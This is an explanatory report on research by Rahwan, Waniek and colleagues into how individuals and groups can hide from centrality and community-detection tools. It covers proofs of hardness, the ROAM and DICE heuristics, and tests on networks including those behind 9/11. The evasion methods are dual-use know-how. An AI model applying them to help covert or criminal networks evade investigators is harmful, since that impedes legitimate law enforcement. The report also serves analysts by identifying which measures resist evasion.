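# Talal Rahwan's research on hiding individuals and communities from social network analysis

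## What did the 2018 study ask, and what do network analysts measure?

Social network analysis is the study of people, organisations or online accounts through the recorded connections between them. Analysts treat each person as a point, called a node, and each connection as a line between two nodes, called a tie. A tie may stand for a Facebook friendship, a phone call or a payment. Software can use the pattern of ties alone to rank people by how important their position looks, or to sort them into groups. Marketers use such software to plan campaigns, and epidemiologists use it to follow outbreaks. Police forces and intelligence agencies have used it for years to look for the leaders of criminal and terrorist organisations.

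In 2018 the computer scientists Marcin Waniek, Tomasz Michalak, Michael Wooldridge and Talal Rahwan published "Hiding individuals and communities in a social network" in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked whether a person or group (the "evader") can escape the standard tools by adding some ties and cutting others. Most people who build and use these tools assume that the people in the network do not react to the analysis. The researchers found that evaders can often escape, at least when the analyst does not expect it. Finding the best set of changes is usually too hard for any known algorithm on a large network, but two simple rules of thumb did well in simulations.

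Researchers already knew that these tools are sensitive to bad data. Waniek (2017) reviews that work in *Hiding in Social Networks*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Warsaw. Stephen Borgatti and colleagues added and removed nodes and ties at random and found that the accuracy of importance scores declined smoothly as the error rate rose, with little difference between the scores they compared. An evader, however, picks the few changes that best hide one particular node, so a score that holds up well against random errors could still be easy to manipulate. Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues studied deliberate changes with the opposite aim and showed that a node can climb an importance ranking by adding only a few ties. Most studies of terrorist and criminal networks, Waniek points out, assumed that the recorded network was fixed and correct. That assumption is doubtful when the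 people being studied are trying to stay hidden.

### Who did the work, and when

According to the article's statement of contributions, Michalak, Wooldridge and Rahwan conceived the study and designed the experiments. Waniek and Michalak turned the questions into formal computational problems. Waniek and Rahwan developed the two rules of thumb, and Waniek wrote the proofs and ran the simulations. At the time, Rahwan was working in Abu Dhabi, Wooldridge at Oxford, and Michalak at both Oxford and Warsaw.

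Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) released the first public version, a preprint titled *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, in August 2016. It already contained both rules of thumb, ROAM for one person and DICE for a group, and the main proofs of difficulty. In the preprint, they described evading the importance scores "without compromising" the evader's influence, but in the 2018 journal version they wrote only of keeping the loss of influence small.

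In 2017, Michalak, Rahwan and Wooldridge set out a research programme in *Strategic Social Network Analysis*, a short paper at the conference of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence research association. They proposed treating network analysis as a game between a "seeker", who chooses the analytical tools, and one or more evaders, who choose ties, with explicit assumptions about who knows what. They wanted to build up to the full game in three steps: evasion against an unsuspecting analyst, then a contest in which both sides act strategically but have only basic moves and known tools, then a contest with more complex moves and possibly new tools. They put the 2016 preprint in the first step and called its setting a "degenerate" case of the game because only the evader acts strategically. This large restriction also applies to the 2018 results.

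Waniek submitted the dissertation in March 2017, while the article was in revision at the journal, which published it in 2018. The dissertation covers the same two problems as the article and adds others, such as how several leaders can hide at once and how to conceal a single tie from software that predicts missing ties.

### Three scores for importance

A centrality measure scores each node by how important its position in the network is. Analysts usually care about how the nodes rank on this score. Rank 1 is the most central, so someone trying to hide wants the highest rank number possible. Rahwan and his colleagues focused on three measures that sociologists and mathematicians had developed by the 1970s and that are still standard.

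In *Supplementary Materials for Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues define all three for both directed networks, where a tie can run one way (following someone on Twitter), and undirected ones, where every tie is mutual (friendship on Facebook). The undirected versions are simpler. Let *n* be the number of nodes, and let the distance between two nodes be the number of ties on the shortest path between them.

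Degree centrality counts a node's neighbours, meaning the nodes it has a tie to, and divides by the largest number it could have:

degree(*v*) = (number of neighbours of *v*) / (*n* − 1)

Closeness centrality depends on how far the node is from everyone else. A node that can reach all the others in few steps scores high:

closeness(*v*) = (*n* − 1) / (sum of the distances from *v* to all other nodes)

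Betweenness centrality captures how often a node sits on the route between two others. For every pair of other nodes, take the share of the shortest paths between them that run through *v*, and add up these shares:

betweenness(*v*) = 2 / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) × (sum of the shares over all pairs)

The factor in front is one divided by the number of pairs, so the result is an average share between 0 and 1. If two nodes have two shortest paths between them and *v* lies on one, that pair contributes a half to the sum.

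A network of seven people, *v*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and *f*, makes the differences easier to see. It has six ties: *v* knows *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and *a* also knows *e* and *f*.

| Node | Neighbours | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *v* | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
| *a* | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| *b*, *c*, *d* | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 6/13 = 0.46 | 0 |
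| *e*, *f* | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 6/14 = 0.43 | 0 |

For closeness, *v* has four nodes at distance 1 and two (*e* and *f*) at distance 2, for a total distance of 8. For betweenness, the six nodes other than *v* form 15 pairs. Only three pairs have a shortest path that avoids *v*: *a* and *e*, *a* and *f*, and *e* and *f*, which are connected through *a*. Each of the other 12 pairs has a single shortest path, which runs through *v*. So *v* ranks first on all three measures and *a* ranks second. Closeness also ranks *b* above *e*, although each has exactly one neighbour, because *b*'s neighbour, *v*, is closer to the other nodes than *e*'s neighbour, *a*.

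The three rankings do not always agree like this. Suppose there are two groups of ten people, everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and the groups are connected only through one other person, who knows a single member of each. That person has two ties, fewer than anyone else, and ranks last on degree. But every path between the groups passes through that person, so all 100 pairs with one member in each group depend on them, which is enough to rank them first on betweenness. An evader who considers only one score may therefore stay visible on another, which is why the 2018 study tracked all three.

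### What the evader wants to keep

A person can easily look unimportant by cutting nearly all of their ties, but the leader of an organisation, or an activist with an audience, presumably has those ties for a reason. The 2018 study therefore measured what the evader would lose in terms of influence, which is the expected number of other people reached by something that starts with the evader, such as a rumour, an instruction or a habit. Calculating influence requires a model of how things spread, and the study used two well-known ones. In both, a node is either inactive or active, time moves in rounds, and only the evader is active at the start.

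In the Independent Cascade model, a node that has just become active gets one chance to activate each of its inactive neighbours, and succeeds with a fixed probability. Waniek compares this to a rumour, which people pass on for a while until it is old news. If the probability is 1/2 for every tie in the seven-person network, *v* reaches each of its four neighbours with probability 1/2 and each of *e* and *f* with probability 1/4, since two attempts in a row must succeed. The influence of *v* is therefore 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 2.5 people. The same calculation for *a* gives 2.25.

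In the Linear Threshold model, influence spreads through social pressure. Each node has a random threshold, between zero and its number of neighbours, and becomes active once at least that many neighbours are active. Waniek gives the example of people who smoke because their friends and co-workers do. Suppose *a* has a threshold of 2 and every other node has a threshold of 1. If *v* starts out active, *b*, *c* and *d* become active in the next round, but *a* stays inactive because it has only one active neighbour. *e* and *f* also stay inactive because *a* is their only neighbour. Because the thresholds are random, influence in this model is again an average over many possible outcomes.

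Cutting a tie can never raise the evader's influence in either model. It is also the only way to lower one's own degree, so lowering centrality conflicts with keeping influence. The study therefore splits the problem into two steps. The evader first uses part of a limited number of changes to lower centrality, then adds ties to regain influence, without restoring the ones just cut. In the formal problem, some ties may also be off limits, since a person may be unable or unwilling to drop a particular contact, and the network has to stay connected.

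### Finding groups

A group may worry instead that the ties among its members will reveal that they belong together, even if each member looks unremarkable alone. Community detection software automatically divides a network into groups with many ties inside them and few between them. It uses only the pattern of ties, without information about whether a group is a club, a family or a conspiracy. Analysts have used these methods to find the associates of a known criminal and to find clusters of proteins that work together in a cell.

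Many of these algorithms search for the division with the highest "modularity", a standard score that is higher when ties are dense within groups and sparse between them. In the seven-person network, a natural division puts *v*, *b*, *c* and *d* in one group and *a*, *e* and *f* in the other. Five of the six ties fall within a group, and the tie between *v* and *a* connects the two groups. If *a*, *e* and *f* were trying to hide that they are a group, this division would reveal all three as members.

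Waniek and colleagues considered only divisions in which every node belongs to exactly one group, which is the more common practice. Some researchers use methods that allow groups to overlap, which is arguably closer to how people live.

### What it means for hiding to be "NP-complete"

Once the scores and budget are set, hiding becomes the optimisation problem of finding the set of at most *b* changes that makes the evader least visible. On seven nodes, a computer can try every option. There are 21 pairs of people, and each change adds or removes the tie between one pair, so there are 1,330 ways to choose three changes. One of the Facebook fragments in the study's experiments has 333 nodes and therefore 55,278 pairs, which gives about 28 trillion ways to choose three changes. For ten changes, the number has 41 digits.

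The theory of NP-completeness is about when to expect a faster method than trying every possibility. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm. The class NP contains those where one can efficiently *check* a proposed solution, whether or not one can efficiently find it. For example, "Can at most *b* changes bring this node's closeness down to 0.4?" is in NP because anyone given a list of changes can make them and recompute the score. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

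*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is quick, but there are far too many possible lists to search. Tens of thousands of problems, in scheduling, routing, logic and elsewhere, are equivalent to this one, so either all of them have an efficient algorithm or none has. Most experts believe that none has, but nobody had proved it by December 2026, when Fortnow was writing.

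That autumn, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI refuted a long-standing conjecture that 3-SAT, a central NP-complete problem, needs fully exponential time. The new algorithm takes less than fully exponential time, but its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the input size, so it is not efficient in the sense that matters here.

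Waniek and colleagues proved that lowering one's degree is easy for an evader, but that nearly every other task is hard in this sense, including lowering closeness or betweenness and winning back influence as efficiently as possible. These proofs are about finding the best solution in the worst case, so they don't rule out a quick method that usually finds a good one. An evader who only needs to drop out of an analyst's top ten doesn't need the best solution.

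## How can one person look less important without losing influence?

The evader in the 2018 study can make at most *b* changes, first to lower a centrality score and then to regain influence. Waniek and colleagues define regaining influence in two ways. In the first, the evader needs a set amount of influence over each person separately, like an organiser who has to reach five particular people. In the second, only the evader's total influence counts, which suits someone who just wants a large audience.

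Lowering degree is easy because a person can do it only by cutting their own ties, and every cut lowers it by the same amount. Lowering closeness or betweenness as far as possible is NP-complete. Recovering influence with the fewest added ties is also NP-hard, under either definition and in both models of how influence spreads.

### Why the best disguise is hard to find

The proof for closeness starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the NP-complete problem of determining whether a network contains a round trip that visits every node exactly once. It shows that a fast method for minimising closeness would also solve this problem.

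The lowest closeness a node can have in a connected network of *n* nodes is 2/*n*. A node has this closeness only if the network is a single line with that node at one end, so that the other nodes are at distances 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The construction starts with a node, *w*, in any network that might contain a Hamiltonian cycle. Three new nodes join the network: the evader, tied only to *w*; *x*, tied to every neighbour of *w*; and *y*, tied only to *x*. The budget is exactly the number of cuts that would leave a single line. The problem is to decide whether cuts within this budget can lower the evader's closeness to 2/*n*.

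If it can, the network that remains is a line. The evader and *y* must be its two ends, since each has only one tie. The line runs from the evader to *w*, through all the other original nodes, and then to *x* and *y*. The last original node before *x* must be a neighbour of *w*, because *x* has no ties to any other original nodes. Restoring the tie between that node and *w* joins the original nodes in a round trip, which is a Hamiltonian cycle. Conversely, given a Hamiltonian cycle, it is easy to work out which ties to cut to get the line, so the two questions always have the same answer.

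The proofs for betweenness and influence use another NP-complete problem, set cover, which is the task of deciding whether a small number of sets can together contain every item on a list.

The closeness proof concerns an unusual evader, who has a single tie and wants the lowest score mathematically possible, which requires reducing the whole network to a line. A real evader has many contacts and mostly needs a fair number of other people to score higher. The proof gives no reason to think that this is usually hard to achieve.

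### How ROAM works

ROAM, or "Remove One, Add Many", uses only information about the evader's own neighbours. One run with budget *b* has two steps:

1. The evader cuts the tie to its best-connected neighbour.
2. That neighbour forms ties with *b* − 1 of the evader's other neighbours, starting with the least connected and skipping any it already has a tie to.

Waniek and colleagues tested the four combinations of picking the most or least connected neighbours in each step on 50 random networks of 100 nodes each. None was best on every measure, but the one they chose did best overall.

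Cutting one of the evader's ties can't raise their degree, closeness or betweenness. Degree falls by one, and closeness can't rise because removing a tie never shortens a distance. Betweenness depends on the evader's share of the shortest paths between other people, and every such path that used the lost tie ran through the evader. If two people lose some of their shortest paths, the evader's share of the rest can't be higher than before. If they lose all of them, the evader's share was already 100%, so it can't rise.

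The added ties don't involve the evader, so they don't change its degree. They can bring the evader closer to the lost neighbour than the cut alone would leave it, but that route now takes two steps instead of one, so closeness can't end up above its starting value. Betweenness can't either. The new shortest routes that run through the evader only replace shorter ones that used the lost tie and so ran through it too, and all the other new shortest routes bypass it.

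This guarantee covers the evader's scores, but analysts mostly look at ranks, which also depend on everyone else's scores. The added ties help lower the evader's rank by raising the degrees of people around the evader. The best-connected neighbour loses one tie and gains up to *b* − 1, so with a budget of 3 or more it can end up with more ties than before.

In the seven-person network from the previous section, *v* has ties to *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and *a* also has ties to *e* and *f*. With a budget of 3, *v* cuts the tie to *a*, its best-connected neighbour, and *a* forms ties with *b* and *c*. (*d* would have done just as well, since *b*, *c* and *d* all start with one tie.)

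| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degree of *v* | 4/6, rank 1 | 3/6, rank 2 |
| Closeness of *v* | 6/8, rank 1 | 6/11, rank 4 |
| Betweenness of *v* | 12/15, rank 1 | 5.5/15, rank 2 |
| Influence of *v* | 0.645 | about 0.514 |

Node *a* now ranks first on all three measures. On closeness, *b* and *c* also overtake *v*, because their distances to the others add up to 10 each, while *v*'s add up to 11. On betweenness, *v* scores 5.5, because it still lies on every route between *d* and the other five people, and on one of the two shortest routes between *b* and *c*.

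The influence figures use the Independent Cascade model with an activation probability of 0.15 per tie, as in the study's tests. Initially, *v* reaches four people directly and two in two steps, for a total influence of 4 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.15² = 0.645. The cut alone would leave 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 and split the network in two. The new ties let *v* reach *a* through *b* or *c*, which brings influence back to about 0.514. So *v* keeps roughly 80% of its influence, compared with 70% without the new ties.

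### How ROAM did in tests

Waniek and colleagues ran ROAM on 24 networks with budgets of 1 to 4 per run:

- nine anonymised fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, with 61 to 786 nodes;
- three terrorist networks, behind the 9/11 attacks, the 2002 Bali bombing and the 2004 Madrid train bombings;
- twelve types of random network, with 100 or 1,000 nodes.

In each network, the evader was the most exposed person, the node with the best combined rank on degree, closeness and betweenness. The researchers ran ROAM several times in a row, up to 20 times on the social media fragments. The evader generally became less prominent, though the size of the drop varied widely. Results were similar in six networks of other kinds, including university emails, Bitcoin payments and trade between countries.

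The best-known example is the 9/11 network, a map of the hijackers and their associates in which the most prominent member is Mohamed Atta, one of the ringleaders. On each of the three measures, Atta fell out of the top ten within four runs (at most 16 changes) with at least one of the budgets. This is a simulation on a map that a researcher published after the attacks, so it isn't evidence that Atta hid in this way. It does suggest that an analyst who relied on one of these measures could easily miss the leader of a small network.

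Among the random networks, ROAM failed most clearly in "scale-free" ones, where a few hubs have far more ties than everyone else. After ten runs in scale-free networks of 1,000 nodes, the top hub still ranked, on average, between first and second on degree, around fifth or better on closeness, and around third or better on betweenness. In random "small-world" networks of the same size, where people have similar numbers of ties and most ties are local, the evader fell by hundreds of places. This is probably because each run cuts one tie, and losing ten ties matters much more to someone who has fifteen than to someone who has a hundred. Hiding was also difficult in the three Twitter fragments, which are dense. The evader still ranked around sixth or higher on degree in all of them after 20 runs.

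Results for influence were mixed too. With a budget of 1, which adds no ties, influence fell steadily. Larger budgets recovered some of it, and with a budget of 4 the evader sometimes ended up with more influence than at the start. In the 2016 preprint, Waniek and colleagues reported that a budget of 4 kept or increased influence in four of six cases (three networks, each under both models of spread). These results don't support a general claim of hiding "without compromising" influence, and the softer wording of the 2018 article fits them better.

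An evader may not be able to see how many friends each friend has, so Waniek and colleagues also tested ROAM with the connections of a random share of people hidden. ROAM chose first among the neighbours whose connections were visible. The loss of performance was negligible in about 80% of the centrality experiments and about 70% of the influence experiments, even when most of the evader's neighbours kept their connections private.

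When three other prominent people also ran ROAM without coordinating, the original evader was often less well hidden, and the effect was larger the closer the others were. One likely reason is that an evader needs prominent people nearby to overtake it in apparent importance, and these people were trying to look less important too. In many of the experiments, though, their changes helped the original evader recover influence.

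Because an analyst might use other scores, the researchers also tested five more measures from UCINET, a widely used commercial package for network analysis, and a combined ranking. One of the five was eigenvector centrality, which gives a node a high score if its neighbours have high scores. ROAM lowered the evader's rank on these measures about as effectively as on the original three, and the effect again varied widely between networks.

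Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) independently tested ROAM in *Garbage in Garbage out*. They simulated police removing the key members of known criminal networks one by one, and measured how quickly each network fell apart. Enough runs of ROAM made centralised networks markedly harder to break up, but had a negligible effect on networks that were already decentralised. This makes sense because ROAM spreads out the ties around a central person, and a decentralised network has few such ties to spread.

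Random errors affect the analysis differently from deliberate evasion. In the same simulations, Yeung and colleagues found that random mistakes in the recorded ties did little harm unless they affected a large share of the people. *Consistent Identification of Top-K Nodes in Noisy Networks* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which an analyst can identify the top nodes by degree despite such mistakes. But it assumes that errors affect each tie independently, so its guarantees don't apply to an evader who concentrates all the changes around one node.

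### What if the analyst expects evasion?

Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures*, list three weaknesses of the 2018 work. Its hardness proofs were about lowering a centrality score, but evaders care about rank. The proofs also assumed that the evader could change ties anywhere in the network, including between strangers. Finally, the 2018 work assumed that the analyst didn't know anyone was hiding.

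To make the problem more realistic, they restricted the evader to cutting its own ties and introducing its neighbours to one another, and asked whether at least *d* other people can end up with higher scores. This problem is NP-complete even for degree. Cutting ties is still simple, but the evader also has to choose which neighbours to connect so that enough of them overtake it. In the proof, the budget is just large enough if the evader can find *k* neighbours who could all form new ties with one another, which is the same kind of problem as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends.

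They model a suspicious analyst with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The analyst moves first, choosing the probability of using each of degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality. The evader knows these probabilities and then changes ties. The evader's payoff combines rank and influence, but the analyst doesn't know how much weight the evader gives each.

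In one version of the game, the evader's gain is the analyst's loss, and the researchers could list every possible move for small networks and budgets. An evader in the 9/11 network who can make three changes has 14,190 options, but all except 60 are worse than some other option whichever measure the analyst uses. ROAM was often among the most rewarding moves, which is good evidence for this simple rule. The analyst's choice of measure made a difference of less than 1%.

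That choice mattered much more when the analyst cared only about finding the evader. This version was harder to solve, so Waniek and colleagues let the evader choose only how to divide a budget among runs of ROAM. The table lists the measure the analyst should use most often, with its average probability.

| Network | Most frequent choice | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale-free | Degree | 94% |
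| Small-world | Eigenvector | 94% |
| Random graphs | Eigenvector | 62% |
| 9/11 | Eigenvector | 89% |
| Madrid bombing | Eigenvector | 73% |
| Bali bombing | Betweenness | 39% |
| Facebook and Google+ | Eigenvector | 86% |
| Twitter | Closeness | 56% |

A hub in a scale-free network can't shed enough ties to stop looking like a hub, so ROAM does badly there and degree does well. Elsewhere, eigenvector centrality is usually the hardest to manipulate, and the researchers recommend it as reliable for many types of network. The Bali network is an exception, perhaps because it is tiny and consists of two parts that only the group's leader connects. The recommendations may depend quite heavily on the evader using only ROAM, since an evader who knew that the analyst favoured eigenvector centrality could look for changes aimed at that measure.

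Waniek, Woznica and colleagues (2023) showed in *Hiding From Centrality Measures* that an evader can often predict how changing a single tie will affect its rank, even without knowing the whole network. Although the exact problem is computationally hard, they also found an efficient method for degree whose result is always within a factor of two of the best possible one.

### Several layers, hidden leaders and whole groups

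ROAM makes the evader give up a direct contact. *Hiding in Multilayer Networks* (Waniek, Michalak and Rahwan, 2020) studies an evader who keeps every contact but chooses the channel, or "layer", for each one, such as phone or email. If the analyst sees all the layers, the choice of layer makes no difference to a count of neighbours, but finding a good enough assignment of contacts to layers is NP-complete for closeness and betweenness. If the analyst might look at any single layer, the problem is NP-complete for every measure.

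They tested four simple rules on random networks with 2,000 nodes and three layers, and none was best against every measure. Putting all contacts in as few layers as possible often helped the evader hide from closeness measured across the whole network, but could leave the evader more exposed to an analyst who looked at only one layer. On average, hiding from measures that used all the layers together was much harder than hiding from measures that treated each layer separately. Analysts therefore benefit from combining data sources when they can.

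Between 2017 and 2021, Rahwan and his colleagues also published work on covert networks whose followers add ties among themselves to hide their leaders. Finding the best ties to add is NP-complete for degree and closeness centrality. *Covert Networks* (Dey and Medya, 2019) added results on how closely an efficient algorithm can approach the best solution.

In *Network Members Can Hide from Group Centrality Measures*, Waniek and Rahwan (2023) studied scores for the importance of a whole group whose members the analyst already knows. The group version of degree, for example, is the share of outsiders who have a tie to at least one member. Adding ties to members can never lower these scores, so the group can lower them only by removing ties. For degree, the best method is quick and disconnects the outsiders with the fewest ties to the group first, because they take the fewest removals. For closeness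 and betweenness, the problem is again NP-complete.

The quick method for degree also worked fairly well against the other measures. In networks of 200 nodes, small enough to find the optimum by trying every option, it achieved between 50% and 100% of the best possible reduction in most cases, the exception being closeness in scale-free networks. In larger networks, cutting ties between members did worse than cutting the group's ties at random. Hiding was easiest in small, sparse networks. Waniek and Rahwan didn't measure how much influence the group loses, but a group that cuts ties to outsiders without adding any presumably loses some.

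## How can a group avoid being detected as a group?

DICE ("Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally") is the 2018 study's method for hiding a group from community detection software. Members cut some of the ties among themselves and form new ones with outsiders.

### Why DICE lowers modularity

Many detection algorithms look for the division of a network with the highest modularity. Let *m* be the number of ties in the network. For each community *C* in the division, let inside(*C*) be the number of ties between its members, and let degree(*C*) be the sum of its members' numbers of ties. Then:

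modularity = sum over all communities of [ inside(*C*)/*m* − (degree(*C*)/2*m*)² ]

The first term is the share of all ties that fall inside the community. On its own, it would be highest with everyone in one community, so the formula subtracts the share expected by chance, which is the squared term. Each tie has two ends, so the network has 2*m* ends, and a community with 30% of them would contain about 9% of the ties if the ends were paired at random. A single community of everyone scores 1 − 1 = 0.

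For example, a network might have 20 ties, with four people who all know one another (six ties) and have two ties to outsiders. Their degrees add up to 2 × 6 + 2 = 14, so as a community they contribute 6/20 − (14/40)² = 0.1775 to modularity. If they cut two inside ties and add two outside ones, they have four of each and a total degree of 12, and their contribution falls to 4/20 − (12/40)² = 0.11. If everyone else forms one other community, the modularity of the whole division drops from 0.355 to 0.22.

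This doesn't guarantee that the four are hidden. Lowering the old division's score makes the software more likely to find a higher-scoring one in the changed network, but if it doesn't find one, it can still return the old division.

Waniek worked out which single change most lowers the modularity of a given division. The best tie to add connects the two communities with the highest total degrees, and the best tie to cut is inside the community with the lowest total degree. Whether adding or cutting works better depends on the division. In the example with 20 ties, adding one tie between communities lowers modularity from 0.355 to 0.316, while cutting one within a community lowers it only to 0.327. Cutting can work better when there are many small communities.

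The best change may not involve any member of the hiding group, so a group that controls only its own ties can't make it. *From Community Detection to Community Deception* (Fionda and Pirrò, 2016), released a month after the DICE preprint, considers only changes that involve at least one member. It derives exact conditions for when a change lowers modularity. Neither of DICE's two moves always lowers it. For example, if a group has most of the network's ties, cutting a tie inside the group can raise modularity by making the communities more equal in size.

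### The method

DICE has a budget of *b* changes, and the group chooses how many of them, *d*, to spend on cutting ties:

1. Members cut *d* ties among themselves.
2. Members form *b* − *d* new ties with people outside the group.

In the tests, the researchers picked all these ties at random. The members don't need to know the rest of the network or which detection algorithm the analyst uses. They would need to know both to look for the best possible changes.

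The 2018 study proves that finding the best changes is hard for an individual, but does not prove this for a group. Waniek expected minimising modularity with a budget of several changes to be NP-hard, but left this open.

The choice of *d* matters to the group in practice. Waniek and colleagues point out in the preprint that the inside ties existed for a reason, while the new outside ties serve only as camouflage. So a group would rather add ties than cut them. But each new tie needs an outsider's consent, and a group that can't get enough outsiders to agree may have to cut more of its own ties.

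### How to score a hidden group

After the changes, the software may divide the group's members among several communities and mix them with outsiders. The study's measure of concealment combines two quantities, which I will call spread and crowd.

Spread is higher when the software scatters the members over more communities, and more evenly:

spread = (communities with at least one member − 1) / ((all detected communities − 1) × (largest number of members in any one community))

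Crowd is the share of outsiders who end up in a community with at least one member:

crowd = (outsiders in communities that contain a member) / (all outsiders)

Both run from 0 to 1, and the tests give them equal weight. (If the software finds only one community, the formula for spread uses 1 in place of the zero in the denominator.)

Suppose a network has 12 people, four of whom want to hide, and the software finds three communities:

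| Community | Members of the group | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 4 |

Two communities contain members of the group, and neither contains more than two of them, so spread is (2 − 1) / (2 × 2) = 1/4. Four of the eight outsiders share a community with a member, so crowd is 1/2. The concealment score is the average of spread and crowd, 3/8.

The formula for crowd is wrong in both the preprint and the Waniek and colleagues supplement. It adds up the outsiders in all detected communities, including those that contain no members of the group, so it always gives 1 if there are any outsiders. This report uses the correct version from Waniek's dissertation. The experiments evidently used it too, since the dissertation plots many scores below 0.5, which the misprinted formula can't produce with equal weights.

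Even the correct measure allows only rough comparisons between algorithms that find very different numbers of communities. If the software finds 21 communities, a group of four can't get a spread above 3/20, even if every member is in a different community. If the software puts the whole network into one community, the score is only 0.5, although the result reveals nothing about the group.

### How DICE did in tests

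Waniek and colleagues tested DICE on the same 24 networks as ROAM, against seven detection algorithms. In each test, they ran the algorithm on the original network and chose the community of median size as the group to hide. The group therefore started fully exposed, with a score of 0. They then alternated between DICE and the detection algorithm for multiple rounds, and repeated each experiment 50 times because DICE chose ties at random.

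The versions of the study differ on the number of rounds. In the preprint and the dissertation, the rounds add up to about one change per member. In the supplement to the 2018 article, the number of rounds equals the number of members, so a budget of 4 means about four changes per member.

The dissertation plots DICE's results for the Madrid bombing network, scale-free networks of 100 nodes and a Facebook fragment of 333 nodes. The scores reach about 0.5 at most, so the groups were only partly disguised, not much better than in the 12-person example. Across all the dissertation's networks, groups were easiest to hide in the Facebook fragments and hardest in a well-known network of 34 karate club members.

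The balance between cutting ties within the group and adding ties to outsiders made surprisingly little difference. A group that wants to keep its internal ties can therefore rely more on adding external ones, provided that outsiders accept them.

The choice of algorithm mattered more. The table lists the seven algorithms from hardest to easiest to fool, on average, in the dissertation's tests with four ties added per round and none cut.

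| Algorithm | How it finds communities |
| --- | --- |
| Infomap | Looks for the division that gives the shortest description of a random flow through the network |
| Betweenness | Repeatedly removes the tie that lies on the most shortest paths, until the network falls apart |
| Walktrap | Uses the tendency of random walks to stay inside a community |
| Spinglass | Treats nodes as atoms in a disordered magnet and looks for a low-energy state |
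| Louvain | Merges nodes to raise modularity, then treats each community as a node and repeats |
| Eigenvector | Repeatedly splits the network in two, using an eigenvector of a matrix |
| Greedy | Starts with every node alone and merges the communities that raise modularity most |

With four cuts and no added ties, the middle of the ranking changed slightly, but Infomap was still the hardest to fool and Greedy the easiest. It makes sense that Greedy and Louvain were among the easiest to fool, since they search for high modularity and DICE is designed to lower it.

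The concealment measure may account for part of the ranking, though. *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search* (Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2024) reports that in one Facebook network, Walktrap finds 357 communities, Greedy 29 and Louvain 19. An algorithm that finds so many communities tends to give low scores for spread, even when the members are well scattered.

An independent comparison by Andrea Lancichinetti and Santo Fortunato, which Waniek cites, also found Infomap the most accurate of these algorithms on artificial networks with known communities. So Infomap seems to give an analyst of an undirected network both accuracy and resistance to DICE. For directed networks, the researchers could use only Infomap and Betweenness, and Infomap was slightly easier to fool.

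They also tested Factions, a detection algorithm in UCINET. It requires the number of communities as an input, so they tried every number from two to eight and kept the division with the highest normalised modularity. DICE hid the groups easily, but Factions is so slow that they could test it only on networks with at most tens of nodes.

### Hiding a group and its leader together

A covert group may want to hide both its existence and its leader. Waniek and colleagues tested doing both at once, with the most central member of each group as its leader. In every round, the leader ran ROAM with a budget of 3, and then the group ran DICE, cutting two ties and adding two.

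The two methods could easily interfere with each other. ROAM adds ties among the leader's neighbours, many of whom probably belong to the group, so the group becomes denser. DICE may give the leader new ties to outsiders, which can make the leader more central. In practice, ROAM had no marked effect on how well DICE hid the group. The leader became less central in most undirected networks but more central in a few directed ones.

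Hiding in this way reduced the leader's influence a lot in some cases and slightly in others, and sometimes increased it. A group that hides like this may therefore make its leader much less effective.

### Was DICE the first method of this kind?

Nagaraja's 2010 paper, *The impact of unlinkability on adversarial community detection*, studied a group that changes its ties, within a budget, to mislead a detection algorithm. Waniek later wrote that, as far as he knew, his dissertation was the first work on social network analysis to treat the people in the network explicitly as strategic, but Nagaraja's paper had already done this for hiding groups. The DICE preprint doesn't cite that paper, and Fionda and Pirrò also wrote that they knew of no earlier research on the problem.

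Nagaraja used an email network of 1,133 people at a university. (The 2018 study's email network has the same number of people and is probably the same one.) A modularity-based algorithm correctly divided the network into two departments, and Nagaraja treated the smaller one, with 302 people, as the group that wanted to hide. He allowed the group to add ties but not cut them, reasoning that cutting ties would disrupt communication within the group.

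The results depended heavily on who formed the new ties:

- A thousand ties between random members and random outsiders hid only about 20% of the group.
- Ties between random members and the best-connected outsiders hid 78%, with a budget of only about 1% of the group's existing ties.
- Ties between the group's most central members and random outsiders hid 80% with a budget of about 2%, and up to 93% with a budget of about 10%.

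This is a problem for DICE, which is the same as the random strategy that did worst when it cuts no ties. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, since Nagaraja measured the share of members whom the algorithm placed with the outsiders, and the group made up more than a quarter of the network. But they suggest that adding random ties may do little to hide a large group, and that choosing those ties more carefully could improve DICE.

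Nagaraja's tests also show the limits of the theory behind DICE. If the division into communities is fixed, the fall in modularity depends only on which communities a new tie connects, not on which people. In the tests, the choice of people made an enormous difference, because the algorithm could look for a new division after each change. Adding more ties sometimes made the group easier to detect, which Nagaraja couldn't explain.

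Nagaraja tested one algorithm on one network and warned that the results might not apply to larger networks. The main contributions of the DICE work were including cuts, testing many algorithms and networks, and providing a general measure of concealment.

### Later methods

Neither DICE nor the concealment measure accounts for whether a group's members can still reach one another after DICE cuts their ties. Fionda and Pirrò addressed this with a score called "safeness", which reflects both how well members can reach one another and their ties to outsiders. Their algorithm repeatedly makes the change that raises safeness the most.

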